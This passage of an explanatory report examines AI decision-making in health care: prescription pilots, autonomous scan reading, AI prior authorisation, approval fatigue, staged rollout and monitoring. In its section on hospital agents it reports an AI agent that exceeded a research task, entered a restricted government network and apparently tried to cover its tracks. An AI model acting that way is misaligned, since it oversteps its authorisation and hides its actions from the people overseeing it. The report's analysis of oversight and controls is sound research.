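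Doctronic also had to prove less than the makers of eye-screening tools did. The 2018 eye trial had numerical targets, and the FDA authorised the tool only after it had met them. Utah's agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for passing or failing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

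### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah began three more AI pilots, for acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI decides whether a patient should have a medicine in the first place, whereas a renewal relies on a clinician's earlier decision.

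However, the AI can prescribe only from a much shorter list of medicines, all applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot lasts a year, and the service starts at $4.99 a month (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

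Acne is a reasonable place to start because an unsuitable cream will usually irritate the skin or fail to work, and the patient can see this and stop. The more worrying errors are missing a skin disease that resembles acne, or prescribing a drug that a pregnant patient should avoid. The pilot's stages are too small to rule these out. If the physicians find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%, and from then on most patients get their prescription without any physician review. Two months into the pilot, no error rate has been published.

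### Scans that no radiologist reads

In some settings, most chest X-rays and mammograms are normal, and radiologists spend much of their time confirming it. An autonomous tool can report the scans it classifies as clearly normal and leave the rest to a radiologist, so it never has to name a disease. The dangerous error is clearing a scan that shows disease, because nobody else will look at it.

The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, a tool that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it on X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1% sensitivity) and missed one of the 617 with critical findings. In their original reports, radiologists had noted abnormalities on 72% of the abnormal X-rays, although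 they sometimes leave out old or trivial findings on purpose.

Because of this caution, ChestLink cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, a specificity of 28%. Including the ten abnormal X-rays it wrongly cleared, it would have spared radiologists 130 X-rays, less than 9% of the total. About one in 13 of those 130 was abnormal, so a hospital that audited only the cleared X-rays would find a much higher error rate than the 99.1% sensitivity suggests. The study was retrospective, so no patient went without a radiologist because of the AI.

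The closest large test for mammograms is also a simulation. *An Artificial Intelligence–based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen et al., 2022) applied an AI to past mammograms from 114,421 Danish women. In this protocol, the AI clears women with low scores, recalls those with the highest scores for more tests, and leaves the rest to two radiologists.

| | Two radiologists | AI protocol |
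|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 1,118 | 791 | 779 |
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| Mammograms that radiologists read | All | 37% |

The 1,118 cancers include those that appeared between screenings, which is why two radiologists found only 71%. The AI protocol would have found 12 fewer than the radiologists did, about one for every 9,500 women screened, and would have cut radiologists' reading by nearly two-thirds.

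The larger mammography trials tested radiologists working with AI, so supporters of autonomy can easily read too much into them. In Sweden's MASAI trial, with more than 105,000 women, screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the number of readings by 44%, but one radiologist still read every low-risk mammogram and two read the high-risk ones. Germany's PRAIM study, which followed more than 460,000 women, also found more cancers with AI, and radiologists made the decisions there too. These are excellent results for radiologists working with AI, but they don't show how many cancers would have been missed if nobody had read the scans the AI classified as normal.

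*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower and colleagues, 2023) gives some indication of how well AI reads mammograms alone. Two radiologists and an AI each assessed mammograms from 55,581 women. The AI's assessments alone would have led to 246 cancer diagnoses, compared with 250 for the two radiologists and 261 for one radiologist with the AI. The AI did about as well as the two radiologists but found partly different cancers, so replacing both radiologists would have led to 15 fewer diagnoses than replacing one.

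In AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, no person read the mammograms that received low AI scores. A cancer on an unread scan comes to light only when the woman notices a lump or returns for her next screening, perhaps two years later. To judge such a programme, researchers therefore have to follow the women for at least that long, as well as count the cancers found at screening.

### What the safer cases have in common

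Automated insulin delivery and eye screening have the strongest evidence. They succeed partly because the AI has a narrow task and an independent measurement can show whether it was right.

| Decision | What can show an error | If the AI cannot decide | How soon an error may appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose | The next glucose reading | The pump returns to a preset rate and alerts the wearer | Minutes to hours, unless the sensor is wrong |
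| Eye screening | A specialist's examination | Staff retake the images, then refer the patient | The next screening, usually a year later |
| Reporting normal scans | A radiologist's reading or a later diagnosis | A radiologist reads the scan | Months or years |
| Prescription renewal in Utah | A blood test or examination the AI may never see | A physician takes over | Weeks to years, or never |

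Correcting errors quickly matters most where a single decision can do serious harm. An insulin pump can safely be slightly wrong hundreds of times a day because it keeps correcting itself. Errors in eye screening take much longer to correct, but the disease also progresses slowly in most patients. A wrongly cleared mammogram is more dangerous because a cancer can spread before the next screening, so AI that reads mammograms has to be more accurate to be equally safe.

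The ability to refuse cases is useful only if the AI can recognise which ones to refuse. Eye-screening software can measure whether a photograph is sharp enough. A pump can detect when its sensor stops sending data, but not when plausible readings are wrong. Doctronic's AI has a harder task because it must detect problems that nobody has mentioned in patients who appear healthy.

Important evidence is missing even for the better tools. Eye-screening studies usually measure examinations and referrals, not how many people keep their sight. Recall notices give the number of injuries from insulin equipment, but not an estimate of how many the same people would have had with manual dosing. The largest studies of AI reading scans alone mostly estimate what would have happened without a human reader. No trial has compared patients whose prescriptions the AI renewed with similar patients who went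 to a physician, and about three months into the pilot, the state acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit.

The levothyroxine renewal could be much closer to the safer cases than it is in Utah. The task is already narrow, and a thyroid test is a cheap, objective measure of whether the dose is right. If the AI could renew only when it had a recent normal result, and if it also received the next result, it would have a good reason to refuse some patients and a way to detect its mistakes. Some patients would need a blood test before their refill, which is less convenient than answering a few questions for $4, but a careful physician would ask for the same test.

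## Operational decisions that AI makes in health care

A decision about money, beds or computers can harm a patient even when the diagnosis and treatment plan are right. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old in Washington State, needed a steroid injection for severe back pain. Medicare refused to cover it on March 4, 2026, and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first application. US Senator Cantwell, who opposes the programme behind the refusal, reports in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* that the pain kept Edgerly from driving or leaving the house while he waited.

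Waiting for a bed can be fatal. *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department and all-cause 30-day mortality* (Jones et al., 2022) studied more than five million admissions in England and estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose move to a ward was delayed beyond six to eight hours after arrival. Staff who can't open a patient's record may miss an allergy, and a leaked record may reveal a pregnancy or an HIV infection to people the patient would never have told.

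These harms are easy to overlook because most are omissions or delays. If Edgerly had given up on the injection, the chart would have shown no wrong drug or dose.

### Medicare's pilot in six states

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including spinal steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Doctors who want to be sure of payment must now request approval first, and a private technology company in each state uses AI to help review the requests. If doctors skip this step, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, so the clinic may not be paid for care it has already given. About 207,500 people in the six states had one of these services in 2024, according to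 *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF.

#### Who makes a denial

The technology company's AI screens the request, and a clinician must review the request before the company can refuse it. If the patient has the procedure anyway, a regional contractor that processes Medicare claims formally denies payment, but it follows the company's decision. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this arrangement in a decision reprinted in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* quotes GAO's conclusion that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

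Officially, AI alone makes none of the refusals. *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, a statement by Virtix Health, the company that reviews Washington's requests, explains that its AI can approve a request but cannot refuse one. This is selective delegation, with a human in the loop only for refusals. Keith Magnuson, the patient in Seattle, learned that AI had refused the injection, but under the rules a clinician must at least have signed off on the refusal. The rules don't show whether that clinician judged the case or merely agreed with the AI.

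AI may approve requests alone, and CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists automatic approval "wherever possible" as an aim. No count of these approvals has been published, so the share of WISeR decisions that AI makes alone is unknown. The share is also unknown for private Medicare plans. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports advocates' claims that AI alone has made some of these plans' decisions, but gives no figure.

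Even a count of automatic approvals could be misleading, because approving every request doesn't require AI. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, according to records that EFF, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the agency.

#### The case for the pilot

CMS argues that the 13 services are prone to fraud and overuse, and that unnecessary procedures expose patients to pain, bleeding and infection. Medicare already had rules on when it would pay for these services, and WISeR is meant to apply those rules faster and more consistently. The pilot excludes emergencies and services where a delay would put patients at substantial risk. CMS planned to exempt doctors, starting in July 2026, if they win approval at least 90% of the time, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization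 in Six States*.

Spending on the 13 services rose from $2.4 billion in 2019 to $12.3 billion in 2024. KFF found that skin substitutes accounted for nearly all of the growth, mainly because their average price per service rose from $2,300 to $21,200. Reviewing requests does not lower prices, but CMS has separately capped what it pays for skin substitutes and expects the cap to cut spending on them by nearly 90%. Of the people who use the 13 services nationwide, 86% have procedures for orthopaedic pain, on which spending hardly changed. So most of the patients who face the new delays are not the ones whose care drove up spending.

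#### Denials, delays and appeals

The available figures come from contractors, opponents and released government records, and each covers only part of the pilot.

| Measure | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved in Texas | About 62% on first submission, 84% after physician review | PYMNTS |
| Refusals by two contractors in the first three months | More than 20,000, and one of the two refused more requests than it approved | EFF |
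| Response time at the University of Washington's hospitals | 15 to 20 days on average, against a target of three | Cantwell |
| Time to complete a procedure, survey of 16 Washington hospitals | Four to eight weeks, up from about two | Cantwell |
| Decision letters overdue in New Jersey in early February | 459, some for requests 23 days old | Hanson |
| Longest wait mentioned in the released records | 83 days | EFF |

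These refusal rates look high compared with those of private insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers refused at least one in eight standard requests in 2025 across three markets. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reported rates from 2% to 25% for individual insurers. The Texas rate after review, 16%, is within that range, but a contractor that refuses more than half of its requests is far outside it. CMS chose the 13 services because it suspected overuse, so the comparison is rough.

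A refusal rate also doesn't measure errors, since refusing 40% of requests would be right if 40% broke Medicare's rules. The Texas figures suggest that many first refusals were premature, because more than half of the requests that failed at first were later approved. Some of those requests probably lacked a document, and others may have met the rules from the start. In HMP Global Learning Network's *The Human Cost of Automated Denials*, clinicians who treat chronic wounds describe refusals that cited missing evidence when the evidence was in the chart. Delays in treating these wounds can lead to infection or the loss of a limb.

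The Hertel Report cites an analysis of private insurers in which patients or doctors appealed only 7% of refusals and won two-thirds of those appeals. With so few appeals, it is hard to tell how many refusals were wrong. If all the successful appeals were justified, nearly 5% of all refusals were wrong on that basis alone. The true share could be far higher, but the two-thirds rate can't be assumed to hold for all refusals, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

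In WISeR, a doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary, but the formal right of appeal applies to denied claims. A claim normally exists only after the patient has had the procedure, so a patient who can't risk the bill has nothing to appeal. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes a milder case of the process wearing a patient down. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road to get one spinal injection because he learned on the first trip that it needed approval. He then skipped a further appointment that the clinic wanted for paperwork.

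#### Paying the companies

Critics object most strongly to the companies receiving a share of the spending that their refusals prevent. To discourage unjustified refusals, CMS audits decisions, makes the companies bear the cost of resubmissions, and can remove an inaccurate company from the pilot. It also pays less for inaccurate or late decisions, and withholds or takes back the payment if an appeal succeeds.

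These penalties may be too weak. According to EFF, a low quality score cuts a company's pay by only 5% to 10%. A company that increased its refusals by a fifth and took the full 10% cut would still earn about 8% more (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), if no additional appeals succeeded and CMS let it stay. The appeals safeguard also doesn't protect patients who give up. GAO found that pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim", which seems to include theirs. A reviewer with this incentive might be willing to accept an AI's mistaken advice to refuse. No released record shows that this has happened, but the incentive is a good reason to measure how often the clinicians disagree with the AI.

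#### What can be blamed on the AI

Before 2026, traditional Medicare seldom required advance approval, so the delays since then reflect a new layer of review as well as the technology used for it. PYMNTS traces some of them to Innovaccer's unfinished website and to tracking numbers that reached Arizona's doctors days after approval. Arizona's contractor told CMS that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson points out that the warning letters CMS sent to four of the six companies don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

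CMS could judge the AI itself only by giving the same requests to the AI and to ordinary claims reviewers, then having independent clinicians decide which applied the rules correctly. Comparing the six states with others would show how the whole programme affects spending and care, but not whether AI reviewed requests better than people would have. Congress may end the pilot before anyone finds out. The temporary law that funds it expires on December 11, 2026, and opponents could use the next spending bill to stop it.

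### AI agents with access to hospital systems

WISeR's AI is used for one kind of question, but an AI agent may be able to read records, send messages and change settings. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey, commissioned by the security vendor Imprivata, of 250 health care officials in charge of security or AI strategy. Agents were in regular use in 28% of their organisations, and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Of the officials surveyed, 72% said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department.

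The 72% is the share of officials who answered yes, not the share of agents that are unapproved. One doctor with an unauthorised note-taking app would be enough for a yes, though even one such app can do real damage. Imprivata also sells products that control access to hospital systems, so it benefits if hospitals are worried.

In 2024, a meeting assistant made by Otter joined an online meeting of physicians at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. The tool belonged to a physician who had left the hospital the year before but was still on the invitation. It transcribed the physicians' discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people invited, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

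The second incident involved Australia's Medicare, a universal public health programme unrelated to the American one. In mid-2026 an OpenAI agent researching public health spending broke into non-public parts of a government network that held information on the programme. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group cited by Bettelheim, the agent appeared to try to cover its tracks. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

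These two AI privacy incidents need different remedies. The Ontario tool joined a meeting, transcribed it and shared the notes, as its makers had designed it to do. The mistake was using it in a confidential meeting, and a better model would have caused the same leak. The hospital could have prevented the leak by removing former staff from the invitation and admitting only people the host recognised.

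The Australian agent was asked to do research and went beyond that task by entering a restricted network, which the research did not require. Training government staff to use AI responsibly would not have helped, because the agent was not the government's. The government could only have secured the network better or detected the intrusion sooner. A hospital therefore has to protect itself from other organisations' agents even if it deploys none. An agent can also exceed its owner's instructions and do harm when an outsider's message takes control of it.

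### Scheduling, staffing and beds

Scheduling looks like an ideal task for a machine because it involves a lot of arithmetic and the results are easy to measure. Few controlled trials exist, but one of the best is favourable. Strömblad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 683 operations at a New York cancer centre to ordinary scheduling or to scheduling based on a machine-learning model's prediction of how long each operation would take (*Effect of a Predictive Model on Planned Surgical Duration Accuracy, Patient Wait Time, and Use of Presurgical Resources*).

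The model's estimates of how long operations would take were wrong by an average of 50 minutes, compared with 59 for the ordinary estimates. Although this improvement was modest, the average delay before the next patient's operation fell surprisingly far, from 49 minutes to 16, and surgeons did not have to wait longer between operations. The trial covered two kinds of surgery at one well-resourced hospital. The model predicted durations, so its mistakes would usually only waste time. It did not decide who should have an operation first, which is riskier because a mistake can kill a patient.

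A schedule can also be efficient on average but unfair to some patients. Clinics often double-book appointments when they expect a patient not to come. In *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2022), Samorani and colleagues used a clinic's data to simulate schedules in which an algorithm double-booked the patients it predicted were least likely to attend. Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing appointments, so the algorithm double-booked them more often, and they waited about 30% longer than other patients. A hospital that measured only the average wait would not have noticed this gap. When the researchers changed the algorithm's goal to minimise the waiting time of the worst-off racial group, the gap disappeared with almost no loss of efficiency.

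The evidence on bed management is less encouraging. Some hospitals have built command centres, where software combines live data on beds, patients and staff and warns of bottlenecks. Johnson and colleagues evaluated the centre at Bradford Royal Infirmary in England and reported in 2024 that they had found little evidence of improvement in patient flow or safety. Staff still made the decisions, so the result is better evidence about AI-supported bed management than about delegating it to AI. Hospitals are also often short of empty beds, which faster assignment can't create.

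Controlled trials of software that sets nurse staffing by itself are even harder to find. *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (Needleman et al., 2011) found that each shift with too few nurses was associated with a 2% increase in a patient's risk of death. Tests of a tool that saves money by cutting staffing close to the minimum would need to measure outcomes such as mortality as well as payroll savings.

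### The outage of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. About 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not receive the correction. Ordinary automation, not AI, had installed the update as designed.

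Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled all its non-urgent operations and appointments on the day of the CrowdStrike outage. Tully and colleagues (2025) measured the wider disruption in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* by checking which hospital services were reachable over the internet. Of 2,232 US hospitals, 759 (34%) had a disruption. They found 1,098 affected services and identified 239 as directly related to patient care, such as access to records and images. Most services returned within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

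The study covered only systems that connect to the public internet, so it may have missed many failures, and some of the failures it counted may have had unrelated causes. It also did not measure the effects on patients. Studies of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment, give a better idea of those effects. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, found that attacked hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients in the first week. Among Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about three in 100 to four. Those attacks usually lasted much longer than the CrowdStrike outage, so its effect per hospital was probably smaller.

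The outage is a good example of correlated failure because it affected so many hospitals. If each of the 2,232 hospitals had an independent 1% chance of a computer failure on any given day, about 22 would fail on an average day, and there would almost never be more than 40 failures. The shared update caused failures at 759 hospitals. Hospitals can normally send patients to a neighbour when their systems fail, but this is much harder when the neighbour uses the same product.

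An AI model that many hospitals use could fail in the same way after an update, but the failure may be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because a bed-management model that has begun to underestimate how sick patients are will continue to assign beds. Having a person approve each decision would do little to protect against either kind of failure. It would be more useful to install each update on a few computers first, as CrowdStrike has since begun doing with this kind of update, and to keep a way of working without the system.

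### Approval by habit

One way to keep AI agents from doing too much is to make them ask a person before they act. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that this is a common security measure but that experts don't always recommend it. One difficulty is that an agent may need to open a dozen files and send several messages to complete one task. If it asks about each action, the person learns to expect to approve nearly every request.

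The best measurements of how people review an AI's requests come from software development. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks permission before it changes files or runs most commands. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably reasonable, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to read the next one closely. Clinicians who see too many medication alerts similarly begin to dismiss the important ones.

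People also tend to give an agent more autonomy as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop). This may be sensible for code, which a developer can usually restore, but it is riskier when an agent can email patient records.

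Besides habit, the design of a request affects how people respond to it. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded responses to more than 25 million browser warnings. When a site's security certificate looked wrong, Chrome users ignored the warning 70% of the time and Firefox users 33% of the time. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the browsers' warnings also looked different and took different numbers of clicks to dismiss. A hospital should therefore test its approval screens by planting a few requests that staff ought to refuse.

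#### Limits on permissions

A hospital can instead make the dangerous action impossible, so that nobody has to refuse it. It could give its refill tool access to one patient's record at a time, let it send only unchanged prescriptions and only to registered pharmacies, and give it no email account. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, suggests credentials that let an agent perform only a specific task for a set time. Kelly's company sells such controls, but the reasoning is sound, because a limit works as well on the thousandth request as on the first, provided that software outside the agent enforces it.

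Limits on what an agent can access can also make human approval more useful. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that confining its coding agent to certain files and network connections cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. If a hospital employee has 100 minutes a week to review 1,000 requests from an agent, that leaves six seconds for each. With 84% fewer requests, the employee has about 38 seconds for each of the remaining 160, which is enough to read most of them. The hospital can then reserve approval for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as sending records outside the organisation.

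But limiting an agent's permissions can't prevent it from making bad decisions within them. The refill tool could still renew levothyroxine for a patient whose dose is wrong. A scheduling system that can access only the schedule could still put an urgent patient last. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, since an agent allowed to read records and send messages can leak a record without exceeding either permission. Someone also has to set the limits correctly and keep them up to date. The Ontario meeting tool got seven patients' details without any special access because the hospital had never withdrawn its owner's invitation.

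## Deciding how much to delegate, and when to take it back

A refill tool that cannot change prescriptions can still renew the wrong ones, so a hospital has to decide which renewals the tool should handle alone. That decision depends on how many errors the tool makes and how serious they are.

### One workload, three arrangements

In this invented example, a health system handles 10,000 prescription renewals. Physicians get 3% of them wrong, and one in 100 of their errors is severe. An AI tool working alone gets 1% wrong, but one in 20 of its errors is severe. Alternatively, the tool could pass the hardest 1,000 renewals to physicians and decide the other 9,000. Physicians get 6% of the hard renewals wrong, the tool gets 0.5% of the rest wrong, and for both, one in 50 errors is severe.

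| Arrangement | Renewals physicians decide | Errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide everything | 10,000 | 300 | 3 |
| The tool decides everything | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| The tool passes on the hardest 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 + 45 = 105 | 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 |

The tool alone makes the fewest errors in total but the largest number of severe ones. To choose, the health system has to decide how many ordinary errors are as bad as one severe error. If that number is *k*, the total harm, measured in ordinary errors, is 297 + 3*k* with physicians alone, 95 + 5*k* with the tool alone, and about 103 + 2.1*k* when they divide the work. The tool alone does less harm than physicians alone as long as *k* is below 101, but less harm than dividing the work only if *k* is below about 2.7. Almost everyone would set *k* higher than that, because an ordinary error may be a late refill and a severe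 one a fatal dose.

Physicians don't have to be more accurate than the tool on the hard cases for dividing the work to help, provided that their mistakes do less damage. The totals don't show this difference. Of the tool's 100 errors, 45 are on the easier 9,000 renewals and 55 are on the hardest 1,000, and about four of those 55 are severe. Physicians make slightly more errors on the same 1,000 renewals, 60, but only about one is severe.

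Almost all of the benefit comes from choosing the right 1,000 cases. If the tool passed on 1,000 renewals at random, there would be 120 errors, 4.8 of them severe.

### How a tool chooses which cases to pass on

The simplest way to sort cases is by fixed rules. A refill tool could send a clinician every request from a patient who is pregnant, who has started an interacting medicine, or whose last thyroid test is more than a year old. Requiring a recent test result also protects against gaps in the tool's information. Staff can easily check such rules, but the rules only cover problems that someone anticipated.

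A tool can also estimate how likely each of its decisions is to be right and refer those below a threshold to a person. Or a second model can judge the same request, and a physician can settle any disagreement. These methods can pick up unusual cases that no rule describes, but they may overlook a case that looks ordinary because the abnormal result is missing, so it makes sense to apply the fixed rules first.

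The tool's stated confidence has to match how often it is right, which is called calibration. To check this, a hospital could have clinicians judge 1,000 renewals on which the tool stated 99% confidence. About ten should be wrong. If 50 are wrong, the tool is letting through five times as many errors as the hospital intended. The check is worth repeating after every update, because further training can weaken calibration. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after its initial training, but much less closely after the further training that turned it into an assistant. GPT-4 is an old model, but an update to a newer one could have the same effect.

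As well as checking calibration, the hospital has to check that the tool is wrong much less often on the cases it keeps than it would have been on the cases it passes to a person. A tool that is right 99% of the time and gives every renewal a confidence score of 99% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help decide which renewals a person should review.

This kind of sorting can improve results even when the AI is less accurate than people overall, if it recognises the cases it is good at. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) tested an AI that was less accurate than the average radiologist when it read every mammogram. The study then simulated letting the AI decide only the mammograms it was confident about, 63% of the total, while radiologists decided the rest. Sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than with radiologists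 alone, and specificity was 1.0 point higher.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes a system that used past cases to learn when clinicians were more likely than the AI to be right, since a case that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for a person. On British mammograms, the system produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers without missing more cancers, and it cut clinicians' reading by 66%.

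Both studies used past scans, so their results depend on the assumption that radiologists would read difficult scans just as well if they saw almost nothing else. Radiologists might concentrate better, or they might tire sooner and report more disease that isn't there. Few trials have let an AI decide the easy cases for real patients. Microsoft's phishing trial randomised its analysts, but they worked on a test set of old emails.

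A hospital could learn more by mixing a few hundred randomly chosen easy renewals into the physicians' queue without marking them. The physicians' answers would show how often the tool is wrong on the cases it normally handles alone, and the physicians would stay in practice on ordinary requests.

### How much evidence a staged release provides

In a staged release, the tool gains authority step by step. It can start in silent mode, where its decisions don't take effect, and then move through stages of progressively lighter review like those in the Utah pilot. A problem early on then affects few patients.

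The early stages reveal common faults quickly, but they reveal very little about rare ones. If the true rate of severe events is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 JAMA article with the apt title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

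| Cases without a severe event | Rates the record rules out | Time needed at 200 renewals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | Half a day |
| 500 | Above 0.6% | 2.5 days |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 50 days |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 150 days |

In the invented example, physicians make a severe error in 0.03% of renewals, and the tool alone makes one in 0.05%. The tool is more dangerous by this measure, but it would still have a 78% chance of completing 500 renewals without a severe error. A hospital that withdrew its reviewers after those 500 renewals would have learned almost nothing about how often the tool makes severe errors.

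Even a safer tool, one that makes severe errors in 0.02% of renewals, has only about a 14% chance of completing 10,000 without one. A hospital shouldn't necessarily reject a tool after a single severe error, but it needs more cases to establish the same limit on the error rate. The upper bound on that rate rises to about 4.7/*n* after one error and 6.3/*n* after two, so one severe error in 16,000 renewals still rules out rates above 0.03%.

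The rule of three also assumes that reviewers notice every severe event, that future patients will resemble those already treated, and that the tool stays the same. If reviewers notice only half of the severe events, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. After a major update to the tool, the earlier cases are weaker evidence, and a cautious hospital would start counting again.

Comparing two rates takes far more data than setting an upper bound. To reliably distinguish severe error rates of 3 and 5 in 10,000, a hospital would need roughly 150,000 renewals by physicians and as many by the tool, which would take the tool about two years at 200 a day. For all errors together, 1,000 renewals each would usually be enough to distinguish 3% from 1%. So a hospital can tell within weeks whether a tool makes fewer errors than its physicians, but it may never be able to tell from its own data whether the tool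 makes fewer severe ones. It can partly avoid this problem by not delegating renewals of drugs for which a mistake is likely to be severe.

Hospitals that use the same version can pool their results, and a tool can process 30,000 old requests quickly. Old records are good for finding common faults, but developers already rely on them heavily. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 50 studies, found that 76% used past data and only 24% tested a system in live care. Almost two-thirds measured only technical performance, with no data on whether clinicians used the tool or how it fitted into their work.

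*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, warns buyers that a regulator's authorisation is not enough evidence that a product is safe in their own setting. Regulatory documents may not show how well the product works for particular groups of patients or with local equipment. A hospital therefore needs to run its own silent trial, even if the tool has a good record elsewhere.

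### Monitoring and stop rules

A tool can pass every stage and then get worse. Suppose an update raises the refill tool's error rate from 1% to 20%, and nobody notices for a week. At 200 decisions a day, the tool makes 1,400 decisions that week and gets 280 wrong, instead of the usual 14 or so. At its normal error rate, it would make about 100 errors in 10,000 renewals.

How quickly a hospital notices a fault depends on when staff check the tool's decisions, as well as how many they check. Suppose a clinician checks ten random decisions every day, and the hospital stops the tool if two or more are wrong. After the bad update, the hospital would have a 62% chance of stopping the tool each day. This would take 1.6 days on average, by which time the tool would have made about 64 errors. The hospital would also stop a tool with a normal 1% error rate about once every 234 days, which seems acceptable.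 If the clinician did the same checks in one weekly session, they would almost certainly find the fault, but only after 280 errors.

Small changes are harder to detect. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the same rule takes about a month to stop the tool. The hospital should also keep a running total over several weeks, because a slow rise can be obvious there even if no single day looks alarming.

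Random samples also often miss faults that affect few patients. If the tool misreads results from a laboratory that handles 2% of requests, a sample of ten requests will usually include none from that laboratory. For each laboratory and drug, software can track measures that need no clinical judgement, such as the share of requests the tool approves, the share it passes on and the average test result. A sudden jump in any of these is a reason to investigate. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, also recommends tracking missing data and how often people override the tool.

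Basile Njei, a physician at Yale quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive, recommends using independent AI "verifier agents" to continually test the models a clinic uses. These could examine every decision instead of ten a day. But a verifier is likely to miss errors caused by a weakness it shares with the tool or by information that both lack, so it should add to the human sample, not replace it.

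Checking a decision on the day it is made will miss some errors. A wrong levothyroxine dose takes about six weeks to have its full effect on a blood test, and in that time the tool would make another 8,400 decisions. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists two relevant unsolved problems: which measurements should trigger action, and how to audit a tool when outcomes arrive late or for only a few patients. In the meantime, a hospital can shorten the delay by ordering early blood tests for a random sample of patients whose prescriptions the tool has renewed.

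#### What happens after an alarm

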